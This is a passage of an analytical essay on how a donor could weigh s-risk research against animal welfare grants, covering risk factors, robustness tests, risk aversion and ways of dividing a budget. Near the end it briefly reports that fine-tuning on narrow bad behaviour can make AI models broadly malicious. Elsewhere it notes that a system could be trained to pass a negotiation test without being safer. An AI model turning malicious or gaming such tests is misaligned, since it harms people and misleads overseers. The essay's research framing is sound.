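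The horizon varies widely between Vinding's own illustrations. In one model, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, where the population spreads through space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. An s-risk that began 2,000 years from now would hardly count in the first model but could count heavily in the second, which would make grant B a serious option again. Vinding replies that discounting the future is only one example of a limited view, but DiGiovanni thinks any other limit would need a justification too.

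Anyone who falls back on ordinary moral values has a version of this problem. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports a judge's remark that any plausible moral view must care about consequences to some extent. For example, you should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. A view that counts the two children but not their distant descendants needs a cutoff for which consequences matter. Most people would be far more confident that they should save the children than they would be in any theory of where that cutoff belongs. The donor can reasonably take the same view of helping the animals through grant A, though with less confidence, because a campaign's effects are harder to trace than a rescue's.

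## Choosing by robustness and qualitative signs

A donor who can't say whether grant B's research has a 47% or a 55% chance of helping may still be confident that hatred between well-armed rivals makes many s-risks more likely. The donor may also be able to tell that one project would do some good in most futures and another in only one. Several methods of choosing rely on judgements like these. They don't require a single overall probability, but they still involve guesses that are easy to overlook.

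### Conditions that make many s-risks likelier

Lack of exercise isn't a disease, but it makes many diseases likelier, so a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Baumann looks for similar conditions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, because he considers it highly speculative to work through individual scenarios. He describes four:

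- Advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space or to simulate minds in detail. Without it, there is a limit to how much suffering people can cause.
- Too little effort to prevent s-risks, because powerful people don't know about them, are racing against competitors or don't care about the victims.
- Weak security and law enforcement, which leave people who want to cause harm free to do so.
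- Polarisation between groups whose values have little in common, which makes compromise harder and escalating conflict likelier.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four conditions would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because good conditions in one area can partly make up for bad ones in another. For example, if a government tries to take everyone's wishes into account, even a few people who care about suffering might get it to adopt measures that take few resources to avoid suffering.

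Suppose, for illustration, that expected suffering is 1 unit in worlds with one of the conditions, 3 units with two, 9 with three and 27 with all four. Removing one condition then prevents 18 units in worlds with all four but only 2 in worlds with two. A project is therefore worth most to a donor if it still works when the other three conditions are present. A treaty that only friendly governments would sign does badly by this standard.

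To screen a project, the donor can ask which condition it would change, how many kinds of s-risk depend on that condition, whether the project would work if the other conditions were bad, and whether it would make any of them worse. An attempt to halt all technological progress would target the most basic condition, but Baumann leaves it out of his recommendations because it would probably provoke a backlash. Grant B does better if its research makes powerful people aware of s-risks in time. Grant A can also pass if its campaigns for farm animals widen the range of beings that people care about, since that would make indifference to digital minds less likely.

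Some of the conditions are more complicated than they look. Baumann notes that more compassion could increase agential s-risks, presumably because a threat to hurt someone works only on people who care about the victim. He also suspects that strong defences may be more worrying than strong weapons, since nobody can deter an invulnerable regime from mistreating the beings in its own territory.

Baumann's list rests on reasoning alone because nobody has observed an s-risk, whereas doctors learned that exercise is healthy by following large numbers of patients. He also leaves open how likely each condition is and how best to change it. A donor can use the list to reject a project that changes none of the conditions or worsens several, but not to decide whether a million dollars would do more against polarisation or against weak law enforcement.

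### Aims that many people share

Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends turning risk factors into positive aims, called proxies because they stand in for the real goal. Preventing s-risks is abstract and never finished, and success may leave no visible result. Ajantaival therefore looks for aims that motivate people, appeal to those with other priorities and are easier to measure. The five main proxies are a larger and healthier movement to reduce s-risks, more concern for suffering, more cooperation, AI systems that are less likely to cause extreme suffering when things go wrong, and safeguards against sadistic or vengeful people in power.

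Ajantaival also describes these aims in terms that people with no particular interest in s-risks could endorse. The "common-ground" proxies include wider moral concern, cooperative norms for new technology, less fanaticism, and institutions that are better at finding the truth. A donor torn between reducing present and future suffering could look for a project that does both, such as one that corrects incentives to ignore harm.

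Both lists draw on Vinding's comparison of worst-case risks to dangerous peaks in a landscape, which people can keep away from without having mapped each one. Ajantaival thinks it is better to keep all the risk factors fairly low than to eliminate any single one, because they make one another worse.

Shared aims make it easier to find allies, but a cause that many people already support is less neglected, so an extra million dollars probably changes less. Measurement is also harder than the lists suggest, since nobody has a unit for inclusive moral concern. A donor could pick something countable, such as the number of AI developers that test how their systems behave in tense negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* named research on such behaviour as one option, because the organisation regards conflict as a major risk factor. But developers could train a system to pass the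 test without making it safer in a real conflict. Ajantaival warns against this kind of mistake, where people pursue a proxy so hard that they lose the goal.

A proxy that sounds safe can even lead to actions that increase suffering. Concern for suffering is on Ajantaival's list and an earlier one by Vinding, and an obvious way to promote it is to widen the circle of beings that people care about. Yet Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* includes an essay titled "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering".

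### Limiting the weight of a single argument

Once the donor has found some promising projects, the evidence about them will conflict. Multiplying estimates lets one huge number outweigh everything else, and Karnofsky argues against choosing that way in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the choice from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how reliable it is.

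In Karnofsky's example, one charity vaccinates children against rotavirus, and another does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts. The vaccination estimate gets two discounts of 50%, while the research estimate gets discounts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%. These leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and 1/8,000 of the research estimate. If the research estimate had started out a million times higher, it would still be 500 times higher after the discounts.

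A cluster thinker considers the same facts but treats the estimate for the research as one weak point in its favour. They choose the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organisation, expert opinion on its side and a better record among charities of its kind. They weigh an argument by how likely it is to survive further investigation, so a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

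A crude, made-up points system shows how this could work for the donor. Suppose the donor gives grant B 1 point for the adviser's estimate and 2 for the neglect of s-risks, and gives grant A 3 points for better evidence and 1 for faster feedback. Grant A wins by 4 to 3. If the adviser claims that grant B is a million times better instead of 1,000 times, the estimate still earns 1 point and grant A still wins. But if the adviser finds good evidence for the original estimate, and the donor raises its weight to 3 points, grant B wins by 5 to 4. Better evidence is therefore more likely than a claim of larger stakes to persuade a cluster thinker to fund work on s-risks.

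Karnofsky's main reason for the limit is that a single bad input can ruin a long calculation. Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them should have been assigned a probability of one in 100,000, the argument would fail. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems combine several models. If one model's output differed from the rest by a factor of 10^10, the likely explanation would be a programming error.

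This caution can lead people to neglect serious s-risks, because cluster thinkers usually count conventional opinion as evidence and demand more support for strange conclusions. A donor in 1824 who reasoned this way would probably have ignored Lewis Gompertz's case against exploiting animals. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including longtermists' views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, and he explores ideas with chains of estimates, but he makes most final choices by cluster thinking.

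The points are estimates too. By giving 3 points to better evidence and 2 to neglect, the donor has weighed one against the other in a way nobody can check. It helps to write the points down before adding them up and then see how easily the result changes. Here, moving one point produces a tie or a reversal, so the donor has little reason to be confident that grant A is better.

### Choosing the smallest possible regret

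Minimax regret is a more formal rule that needs neither probabilities nor points. An option's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves there than the best option would have. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table below uses invented numbers for the units of suffering that three options would prevent in three futures.

| Option | Conflict causes an s-risk | Neglect of digital minds causes an s-risk | No s-risk | Largest regret |
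|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow research on conflict | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Broad work on institutions | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Near-term work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The best results in the three futures are 10, 6 and 2. Broad work falls short of them by 4, 0 and 1, so its largest regret is 4. The largest regret for narrow research is 6, which occurs if the s-risk involves digital minds. For near-term work it is 8, which occurs if the s-risk involves conflict. The rule therefore selects broad work, because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

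This result depends on the size of the first entry. If narrow research would prevent 20 units in the conflict future, broad work could fall short by 14 and near-term work by 18, while the largest regret for narrow research is still 6. Narrow research wins whenever the entry exceeds 12. The donor doesn't need to estimate how likely a conflict is, but still has to estimate how much suffering it would cause, to within about 20%.

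Leaving out probabilities can also lead people to choose work that prevents less suffering on average. In the original table, broad work prevents more suffering on average than near-term work only if the combined probability of the two s-risks is above 20%. Someone following the rule would choose broad work even if that probability were one in a million.

With the adviser's original figures, this flaw is very large. Grant A prevents 10^6 units whether or not an s-risk is coming. If one is coming, grant B prevents one-billionth of 10^20 units in expectation, or 10^11; otherwise it prevents nothing. The largest regret from choosing grant A is therefore about 100,000 times the largest regret from choosing grant B. Expected value favoured grant B by a factor of only 1,000, because it accounted for the 1% chance of an s-risk. A donor who adopts minimax regret to limit the influence of vast speculative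 stakes will therefore give them more influence than expected value would.

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose someone suggests a reckless campaign that would prevent 13 units of suffering in the conflict future and none in the digital minds future, and would add 10 units if no s-risk was coming. The campaign's largest regret is 12, so the donor rejects it. But it raises the best result in the conflict future from 10 to 13. The largest regret for broad work is now 7, so the rule selects narrow research, whose largest regret is 6.

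The donor could avoid this by comparing options two at a time and preferring whichever has the smaller maximum regret. Clifton, in judging Vinding's competition entry, said he would look towards a rule of this kind if he were developing the idea of graded preferences. But he also notes in his comments, which Aldred and Tremlett published, that the rule can produce cyclic preferences. For example, if option A prevents 3, 2 and 1 units in the three futures, B prevents 0, 4 and 2, and C prevents 1, 1 and 4, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

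Methods like these are more useful when planners have a good model of what they are planning for. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy*, a dissertation on choosing under deep uncertainty, includes a stress test of California's strategy for reopening during the COVID-19 pandemic. Plans that adapted to events did better than fixed ones. Epidemiologists understood roughly how infections spread, so they could simulate a wide range of futures. For s-risks, the table's columns cover only the futures that somebody has thought of.

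### Learning before choosing

The success of adaptive plans suggests keeping options open. The donor could save the money until more is known, or pay for research and training that would help future donors choose. Vinding recommended research and flexible resources in his entry to the competition.

The value of learning depends on how much a study can reveal. In the donor's case, grant B was worth −5 times grant A at one end of the range and 5 times at the other. Suppose these are the only possibilities, and a study costing a tenth of the budget would reveal which is true. The donor would then spend the remaining nine-tenths on grant B if it is worth 5 times grant A, and on grant A otherwise. This plan has a higher expected value than funding either grant immediately if the chance that grant B is the better one is between about 3% and 92%. A donor who has no idea what that chance is could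 still reasonably pay for the study.

That example assumes the study is always right. If instead good and bad news are equally likely and the study is right only 60% of the time, even good news makes grant B worth no more than grant A, so the donor has wasted a tenth of the money on the study. On these figures, the study has to be right at least 62% of the time to pay for itself. Research on s-risks may not be right even that often, and nobody could check whether it was.

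Waiting can also do harm. DiGiovanni points out that other donors might copy someone who saves and miss an urgent opportunity as a result. Research might also draw attention to a strategy that turns out worse than what the donor would otherwise have done. And savings are of little use if a bad state of the world becomes permanent before anyone spends them. These side effects may seem far-fetched, as do many of the benefits of waiting.

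### Running a proposal through two tests

People often call a project robust without testing whether it is. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes a test that he credits to Anni Leskelä. By this test, an intervention is robust to the extent that the case for it doesn't depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered ways it could backfire.

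A project is outcome-robust if its target is worth reaching, and implementation-robust if it reaches the target without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

Work on AI safety can fail the first test because a future ruled by humans may not be better than one ruled by AI. It can fail the second by making AI companies complacent, which would increase the danger from AI, or by making extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers, more likely.

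The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), for example, asked donors to fund introductory fellowships for new researchers, along with its own research and outreach. The natural goal of the fellowships is to increase the number of capable people who study s-risks.

More of these researchers could notice a danger in time, and a field this small has probably missed a good deal. But they could also publish ideas that help someone make threats, or campaign effectively for a harmful policy. The value of having more researchers depends on whether their research helps, and the donor couldn't narrow the chance that it does any further than 40% to 60%. So the target isn't clearly outcome-robust. A narrower target might come closer, such as more researchers who share dangerous findings only with people who need them, and who abandon a project when it starts to look harmful.

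Some of the implementation is easier to check. The Center could compare its fellows with equally qualified applicants it turned away and count how many in each group study s-risks three years later. Side effects are harder to measure. The fellowships might draw people away from other valuable work. Outreach might tie s-risks more closely to one ethical view, a link Ajantaival already lists among the field's problems. If AI developers then dismissed the subject, the damage could exceed the benefit of a few extra researchers.

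Results could therefore show that the fellowships produce researchers, but the rest of the case would remain a matter of judgement. The Center on Long-Term Risk faces the same problem as the Center for Reducing Suffering. Its plans for 2025 included research into when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks, so it evidently didn't consider that question settled.

### Whether any strategy is robust

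Vinding (2022) argues, in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, against concluding that nothing passes just because even training researchers doesn't clearly pass. Chess players can't foresee how a game will unfold, but they know that losing pieces for no reason is a bad idea. Politicians can't predict a campaign in detail, and engineers can't predict every problem on a large building project, but both can tell good plans from bad ones.

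Vinding accepts that these people have much narrower aims than someone who wants to help all sentient beings. He expects uncertainty about strategies to grow as the aim becomes broader, but to remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. He points out that in many video games, the best strategies would stay the same however large the designers made the world. Players would still gather resources, learn more and strengthen their position. To reduce suffering, he suggests building a movement and its capacity, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation.

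A donor can indeed compare two strategies without forecasting the future in detail. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, and players have learned what works from a vast number of finished games. A larger video game still has the same rules, whereas the far future might not. Vinding says his three strategies seem especially robust to him, but he doesn't test them against particular ways they could fail.

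History is a closer comparison than games. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and better institutions were worth promoting. These still look like good choices. DiGiovanni considers this only weak evidence, because familiar economic and social forces determined how those choices affected people over the next two centuries, while very different forces might determine the welfare of all sentient beings in the far future. Farm animals are already an exception, and a serious one for a donor who cares mainly about suffering, since the stability and prosperity that helped humans may also have helped factory farming grow.

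DiGiovanni finds the same gap in other methods of choosing under unawareness. Simple rules are reliable only if the complicated, remote effects of following them are small or cancel out, and he sees no reason to expect either. A donor who tries to prevent a bad permanent state needs to know which states are worse and how to steer toward the better ones. Leaving the decision to better-informed successors has a similar problem, because the donor still has to predict how today's actions will affect what those successors want and can do. He thinks cluster thinking has the same gap, because even a donor who can tell which perspective is most reliable still needs to know which grant is better from that perspective.

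Elias Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary of his own argument, doubts that the risks of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism outweigh the intuitive benefits. Many people will share this doubt, but DiGiovanni is right that anyone who calls a strategy robust across the whole future should explain why it would work across that whole future. None of the methods here provides that explanation, because each depends on guesses about weights, stakes or which futures to consider.

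Vinding's argument is stronger when the choice is between two projects with the same aim and similar remote effects. Suppose grant B could pay either for a public catalogue of the most frightening threats an AI system might make, or for a study of how to defuse such threats, with dangerous details kept private. The donor can explain why the catalogue is more likely to backfire and has no comparable reason to fear the study. DiGiovanni's claim that no two actions can be compared is much harder to believe here than it is for grant A and grant B, whose remote effects have little in common. The donor can therefore choose the study over the catalogue and still not know whether the study is better than grant A.

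## Dividing money and research time

Until now, each grant would have taken the donor's whole million dollars. If both recipients would accept part of it, the donor can fund both and must decide how much to give each. Even if the donor trusts the estimate that grant B is worth 2.5 times as much as grant A, that estimate doesn't determine how to divide the money.

### From a ranking to a budget

Someone who maximises expected value gives each dollar to the cause where it does the most good. If grant A always prevents 1 unit of suffering per dollar and grant B always prevents 2.5, grant B gets the full million, and it would even if it were only 1% better.

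Such a donor divides the money only when returns diminish. A research group usually hires its best candidate first, so later dollars achieve less. Suppose grant B's first dollar prevents 5 units and this figure falls steadily to zero at the millionth dollar, which keeps the average at 2.5. If x is the share of the money that grant B gets, the donor should stop funding it when

5 × (1 − x) = 1, or x = 0.8

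Grant B then gets $800,000 and grant A gets $200,000. This split prevents 2.6 million units, compared with 2.5 million if grant B had received the whole budget. At the adviser's original ratio of 1,000, grant A would get only $500 by the same reasoning. Diminishing returns therefore lead to a substantial split only if the causes are fairly close to begin with, or if the budget is large compared with what the better cause can use.

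A research group can divide its time in the same way. The tenth person to study a question probably adds less than the first, so at some point the next researcher should work on a different question, even if it matters less.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Many people dislike risk, so they don't want to maximise expected value. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck 2024) describes three kinds of risk aversion that Rethink Priorities has modelled. These have very different effects on the case for s-risk work.

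People who are averse to the worst outcomes give those outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind, called risk-weighted expected utility. An outcome's weight is

r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better),

where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the weight is just the probability. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. In the donor's case there is a 99% chance of avoiding an s-risk, so the s-risk gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, instead of 1%. Small changes in its probability also count about twice as much. On the adviser's original figures, grant B goes from 1,000 times the value of grant A to about 1,980 times. At the corrected ratio, it goes from 2.5 to about 5.

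This increase is modest. Even with r(p) = p³, a rare worst outcome would get only about three times the weight of its probability. The extra weight also applies to any harm the research causes, so if the research is more likely to backfire than to help, this kind of risk aversion makes grant B look worse.

People who are averse to making no difference care about what their own money changes. On the adviser's original figures, grant B has a 10^-11 chance of preventing 10^20 units and otherwise achieves nothing. If the donor applies r(p) = p² to that chance, it shrinks to 10^-22, so grant B is worth 0.01 units, while grant A is still worth 1 million. The same function and estimates can therefore make grant B look almost 2,000 times better than grant A when the donor considers the state of the world, and 100 million times worse when the donor considers their own contribution to it.

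Clatterbuck briefly found this second way of thinking plausible but is now less inclined towards it. It seems an odd attitude for someone concerned about the victims, since it makes no difference to them which donor helped.

The remaining kind is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are unclear. Suppose the donor thinks the chance that grant B helps is somewhere between 50% and 60%. Grant B is then worth between 0 and 5 times as much as grant A, with a midpoint of 2.5. A donor who gives 90% of the weight to the low end and 10% to the high end would value grant B at half as much as grant A, and so choose grant A. If the range were 40% to 60%, the midpoint would be zero, so even a donor who weighted both ends equally would choose grant A.

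Clatterbuck became more ambiguity-averse while working on these comparisons. Much of the estimated value of existential risk work came from something like a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, and Clatterbuck could not tell whether the chance was really one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion. An ambiguity-averse donor also has a reason to fund research that would narrow such ranges, if any research can.

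### Rethink Priorities' comparisons

In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. One of its researchers, Laura Duffy, considered only the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that the population and the value of each life would stay about the same. She varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and how much risk a billion dollars removes.

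According to surveys that Duffy drew on, researchers typically think an effective project cuts existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Below about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, work on existential risk was roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets. Projects that cut risk by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as bed nets, and even very implausible assumptions raised this only to about 100 times. Campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as work on existential risk in every plausible scenario, given Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can suffer.

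By comparison, the donor's adviser expects each dollar to achieve very little. If $1 million lowers the probability of an s-risk by 10^-11, $1 billion would lower it by 0.0001 basis points, a thousandth of the low end of the surveyed range. Grant B's original advantage came almost entirely from the 10^20 units at stake.

Rethink Priorities' results under different attitudes to risk were broadly as follows.

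| Attitude | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Aversion to the worst outcomes | Favours work on existential risk, unless the chance of backfire is high |
| Aversion to making no difference | Favours global health; speculative work on existential risk quickly becomes worse than nothing |
| Ambiguity aversion | Same as aversion to making no difference |

Animal welfare did well under all three, because it is likely to help many animals. But in Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, one kind of risk aversion strengthened the case for helping insects, which are numerous but may not be sentient, and two other kinds weakened it. Digital minds could raise the same problem.

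Clatterbuck tentatively suggests that some work against catastrophes does well under every attitude to risk. Protective equipment and air filters are unlikely to make a pandemic worse, and they are useful even if no extreme pandemic comes. Searching for dangerous viruses does badly because the results could be misused. A donor could look for s-risk projects that share the advantages of air filters. Better political institutions, for example, would probably help people even if no s-risk was ever going to happen.

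The research left out most of what matters to someone focused on suffering. Another researcher, Arvo Muñoz Morán, modelled the value of the long-term future under different assumptions about growth and risk. In his model, a future with rapid growth, in which today's high risk of extinction soon falls, was 110 million times as valuable as one where growth and risk stay constant. But the model varied only the number of individuals, not how well each one lives, and a vast population could also suffer enormously. Clatterbuck acknowledges that the worst case may be a long and terrible future rather than extinction, and that people who are averse to the worst outcomes should perhaps care more about how humanity survives than whether it does.

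Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, turns comparisons like these into a budget. According to the organization's *Methodology*, the researchers simulate what each recipient achieves in its own units, such as years of chicken suffering averted. They then score the results under each worldview and divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million.

At the launch, five of the 14 worldviews gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. The researchers placed 30% of their confidence in these five, under which s-risk research would have almost no value. It would also score poorly under a risk profile that discounts the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, since nearly all of grant B's benefit comes from successes much rarer than that.

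A commenter on the launch post questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities replied that it had already applied a 40% discount to everything except AI work, and that raising this to 90% would not send much more money to AI. The 40% came from informal conversations and the judgement of the organization's chief executive, Marcus Davis, so the small effect of raising it is more reassuring than the discount itself.

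None of the fund's recipients specialises in s-risks. According to the launch post, Rethink Priorities scores work on global catastrophes by the expected years of life it saves. On that measure, a grant that made a future civilisation less cruel, but no more likely to survive, would score zero. The organisation lists digital minds and AI welfare as possible later additions. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that the worst cases are s-risks and that people averse to the worst outcomes should prioritise them, unless we are clueless about how to prevent them. A donor deciding how much s-risk work should get can therefore use the fund's method but not its allocation.

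### When risk aversion seems to recommend extinction

Aversion to the worst outcomes can have the alarming implication that we should hasten human extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) compares a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely with one that makes it slightly more likely. He assigns a probability to each of four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. His main example represents risk aversion with the function r(p) = p^1.5, which reduces the weight given to a probability p of a better outcome. Someone with this attitude would be about equally happy with a guarantee of seeing 35 new bird species and a 50% chance of seeing 100, with none otherwise.

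| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value favours preventing extinction. But after weighting for risk aversion, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so a person this averse to risk should prefer the charity that hastens extinction.

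Pettigrew suggests that the conclusion might apply even to people who don't mind risk. He thinks that when a choice could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. For example, the leader of eight roped climbers should turn back if three of them would refuse a dangerous ascent, even if the other five want to go on.

He doesn't endorse hastening extinction. He says he doesn't know what to conclude and hopes the argument will make people think harder about risk. The argument is most useful for testing how much extra weight to give the worst futures.

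Pettigrew shows that the result holds for any probability of extinction, but it depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. He assumes that probability is 1 in 10 million. His model's recommendation reverses if it is below about 1 in 24 million, and nobody could tell those two probabilities apart. The recommendation also reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumes.

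The reply that matters most to a donor is in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by making good futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. A donor can try to do this by working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, for instance. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely. So if the worst futures deserve extra weight, this supports work to prevent s-risks rather than work to end humanity.

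They also reject the idea that we must adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent would explain more naturally why the climbers' leader should turn back, though they don't claim that this duty exists. Another problem is that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose children grow up to like risk if raised in a city and to dislike it if raised in a suburb, and both groups face the same gamble between a happy life and an unhappy one. If we judge each child's prospects by that child's own attitude, parents should choose the city, even if life there is slightly worse in every outcome.

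Their strangest example concerns the weighting itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets will both become terrible and a 70% chance that both will become wonderful. With r(p) = p², this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If humanity waits before going extinct, it may develop the technology to prevent the gamble on the other planet too. Yet the theory recommends extinction now, which scores −2, over waiting, which scores −15.5. This is because the chance of a middling result reduces the weight of the best outcome more than that of the worst.

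None of this makes it irrational to give bad futures some extra weight. But a donor whose case for grant B depends on that weight should check whether a slightly different weighting function would reverse the conclusion. At the corrected ratio of 2.5, grant B is already ahead without the extra weight.

### Dividing money between moral views

Risk aversion can also be a reason to fund several projects at once. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each justify dividing money between charities. Suppose two research projects each have an independent 50% chance of success. A donor who funds only one has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If the donor splits the money equally between them, and half the money brings half the benefit, the average result is the same but the chance of achieving nothing falls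 to 25%.

People also divide money because they hold more than one moral view. Tomasik works both to reduce suffering in the near term and to reduce it across all time, and he devotes at least 40% of his resources to the near term. He reasons that splitting is rational for someone with more than one utility function, or way of scoring outcomes. He doesn't have to think the two kinds of work do equal good on a single scale.

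The donor could do something similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that the donor has 60% credence in a far-future view, on which all suffering counts, and 40% in a near-term view, on which only foreseeable effects count. Grant A is worth 1 unit per dollar on both views. Grant B is worth 2.5 units per dollar on the far-future view and nothing on the near-term view.

One rule, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to average each grant's scores across the views, weighted by credence, and fund the grant with the highest average. Grant B averages 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, which beats grant A's 1, so it gets the whole $1 million. Another rule is to divide the money among the views in proportion to credence and spend each share on the grant that view favours. Grant B then gets $600,000 and grant A gets $400,000.

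| Credence in the far-future view | Grant B's value on that view | Grant B's share by averaging | Grant B's share by proportional division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| 35% | 2.5 | $0 | $350,000 |
| 35% | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $350,000 |
| 60% | 0.5 | $0 | $0 |

Averaging makes sense only if a unit of value means the same thing on both views and the donor trusts the estimate of 2.5. With the adviser's original estimate of 1,000, averaging would send all the money to grant B even at a tiny credence in the far-future view, which a donor worried about fanaticism will see as a danger.

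Proportional division prevents a huge estimate of future suffering from eliminating near-term funding, but only by ignoring how much is at stake. Grant B gets $350,000 whether it is 2.5 or 1,000 times as good as grant A. The donor also needs a reason to divide money according to credences, since having a credence in a view doesn't by itself justify giving that view a matching share.

The rules give closer results if returns diminish. If grant B's first dollar is again worth 5 units on the far-future view and its last dollar is worth nothing, averaging gives the grant about $667,000, and proportional division still gives it $600,000.

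A compromise can also produce a different split. In Nash bargaining, a donor multiplies together what each view gains from the whole budget, after raising each gain to the power of the credence in that view, and chooses the split with the largest product. With constant returns and no money spent if the views can't agree, the donor would maximise

(1 + 1.5x)^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

where x is grant B's share. The result is one third, or about $333,000. Grant B gets less than under proportional division because the far-future view also counts grant A's benefits, while the near-term view sees nothing good in grant B.

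Rethink Priorities uses six methods to combine worldviews and takes a weighted average of the resulting allocations. Its *Frequently asked questions* states a preference for bargaining methods, partly to stop one extreme view from taking over the budget. Averaging avoids relying on any single method, but the researchers still have to choose the weights. They caution against treating the result as accurate to the nearest percent.

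### What organisations do in practice

The main s-risk organisations are small enough for the donor's million dollars to matter a great deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 towards its 2026 plans in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It wanted to hire up to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to pay for computing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk divides its research among three subjects. The first is the personas that AI models adopt. Developers who fine-tune a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more generally, and the organisation considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks. The second is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off. The organisation plans to turn this work into specific requests to AI companies.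 The third is "strategic readiness", which covers when it would be safe to put the other two kinds of work into practice and how they might backfire.

The Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000 in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The first $100,000 would keep its most important staff, and the full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time employees and a larger fellowship programme. This breakdown is more useful to a donor than a single target, because keeping an organisation going may be worth much more, or much less, than expanding it.

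Together, the two organisations sought $600,000 for 2026. A donor considering giving them the whole million should find out what they could do with the other $400,000, rather than assume it would do as much good per dollar. A donor deciding now should also ask for the current targets and how much has already been raised.

Some large funders pay for this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors. Their donations don't show how highly they rank s-risks, since a foundation can support a group without making its cause a priority. 80,000 Hours gives less attention to s-risks than to extinction.

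Neither fundraising appeal gives a probability for an s-risk or bases its budget on one. Rethink Priorities publishes far more of its calculations, but s-risks aren't an explicit input. None of these organisations has shown how it used a probability of astronomical suffering to set a particular sum of money.

Leaving the probability of an s-risk unstated isn't necessarily a fault. An organisation deciding whether to hire a third researcher learns little from knowing whether that probability is 1% or 2%. But a donor choosing between s-risks and animal welfare is implicitly judging the probability, and will find that judgement hard to correct if nobody has written it down.

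### A record of the decision

A funder can keep the record to one page. Suppose the donor adopts proportional division with the invented credences above. The record might read:

- **Definition:** An s-risk means at least 10^16 units of suffering before the year 3000.
- **Ranges:** The chance of an s-risk is 0.1% to 10%. The suffering at stake is 10^16 to 10^24 units. The research cuts the risk by between one part in a trillion and one part in a million if it works. The chance that it helps overall is 40% to 60%.
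- **Corrections:** The adviser's estimate was 1,000 times grant A. Allowing for its roughness reduced this to 25, and allowing for backfire at a 55% chance of helping reduced it to 2.5. The 55% is a working figure that the donor can't defend against 50%.
- **Attitude to risk and method of division:** No extra weight for the worst outcomes and no penalty for a small chance of making a difference. With 60% credence in the far-future view, grant B gets $600,000 and grant A gets $400,000.
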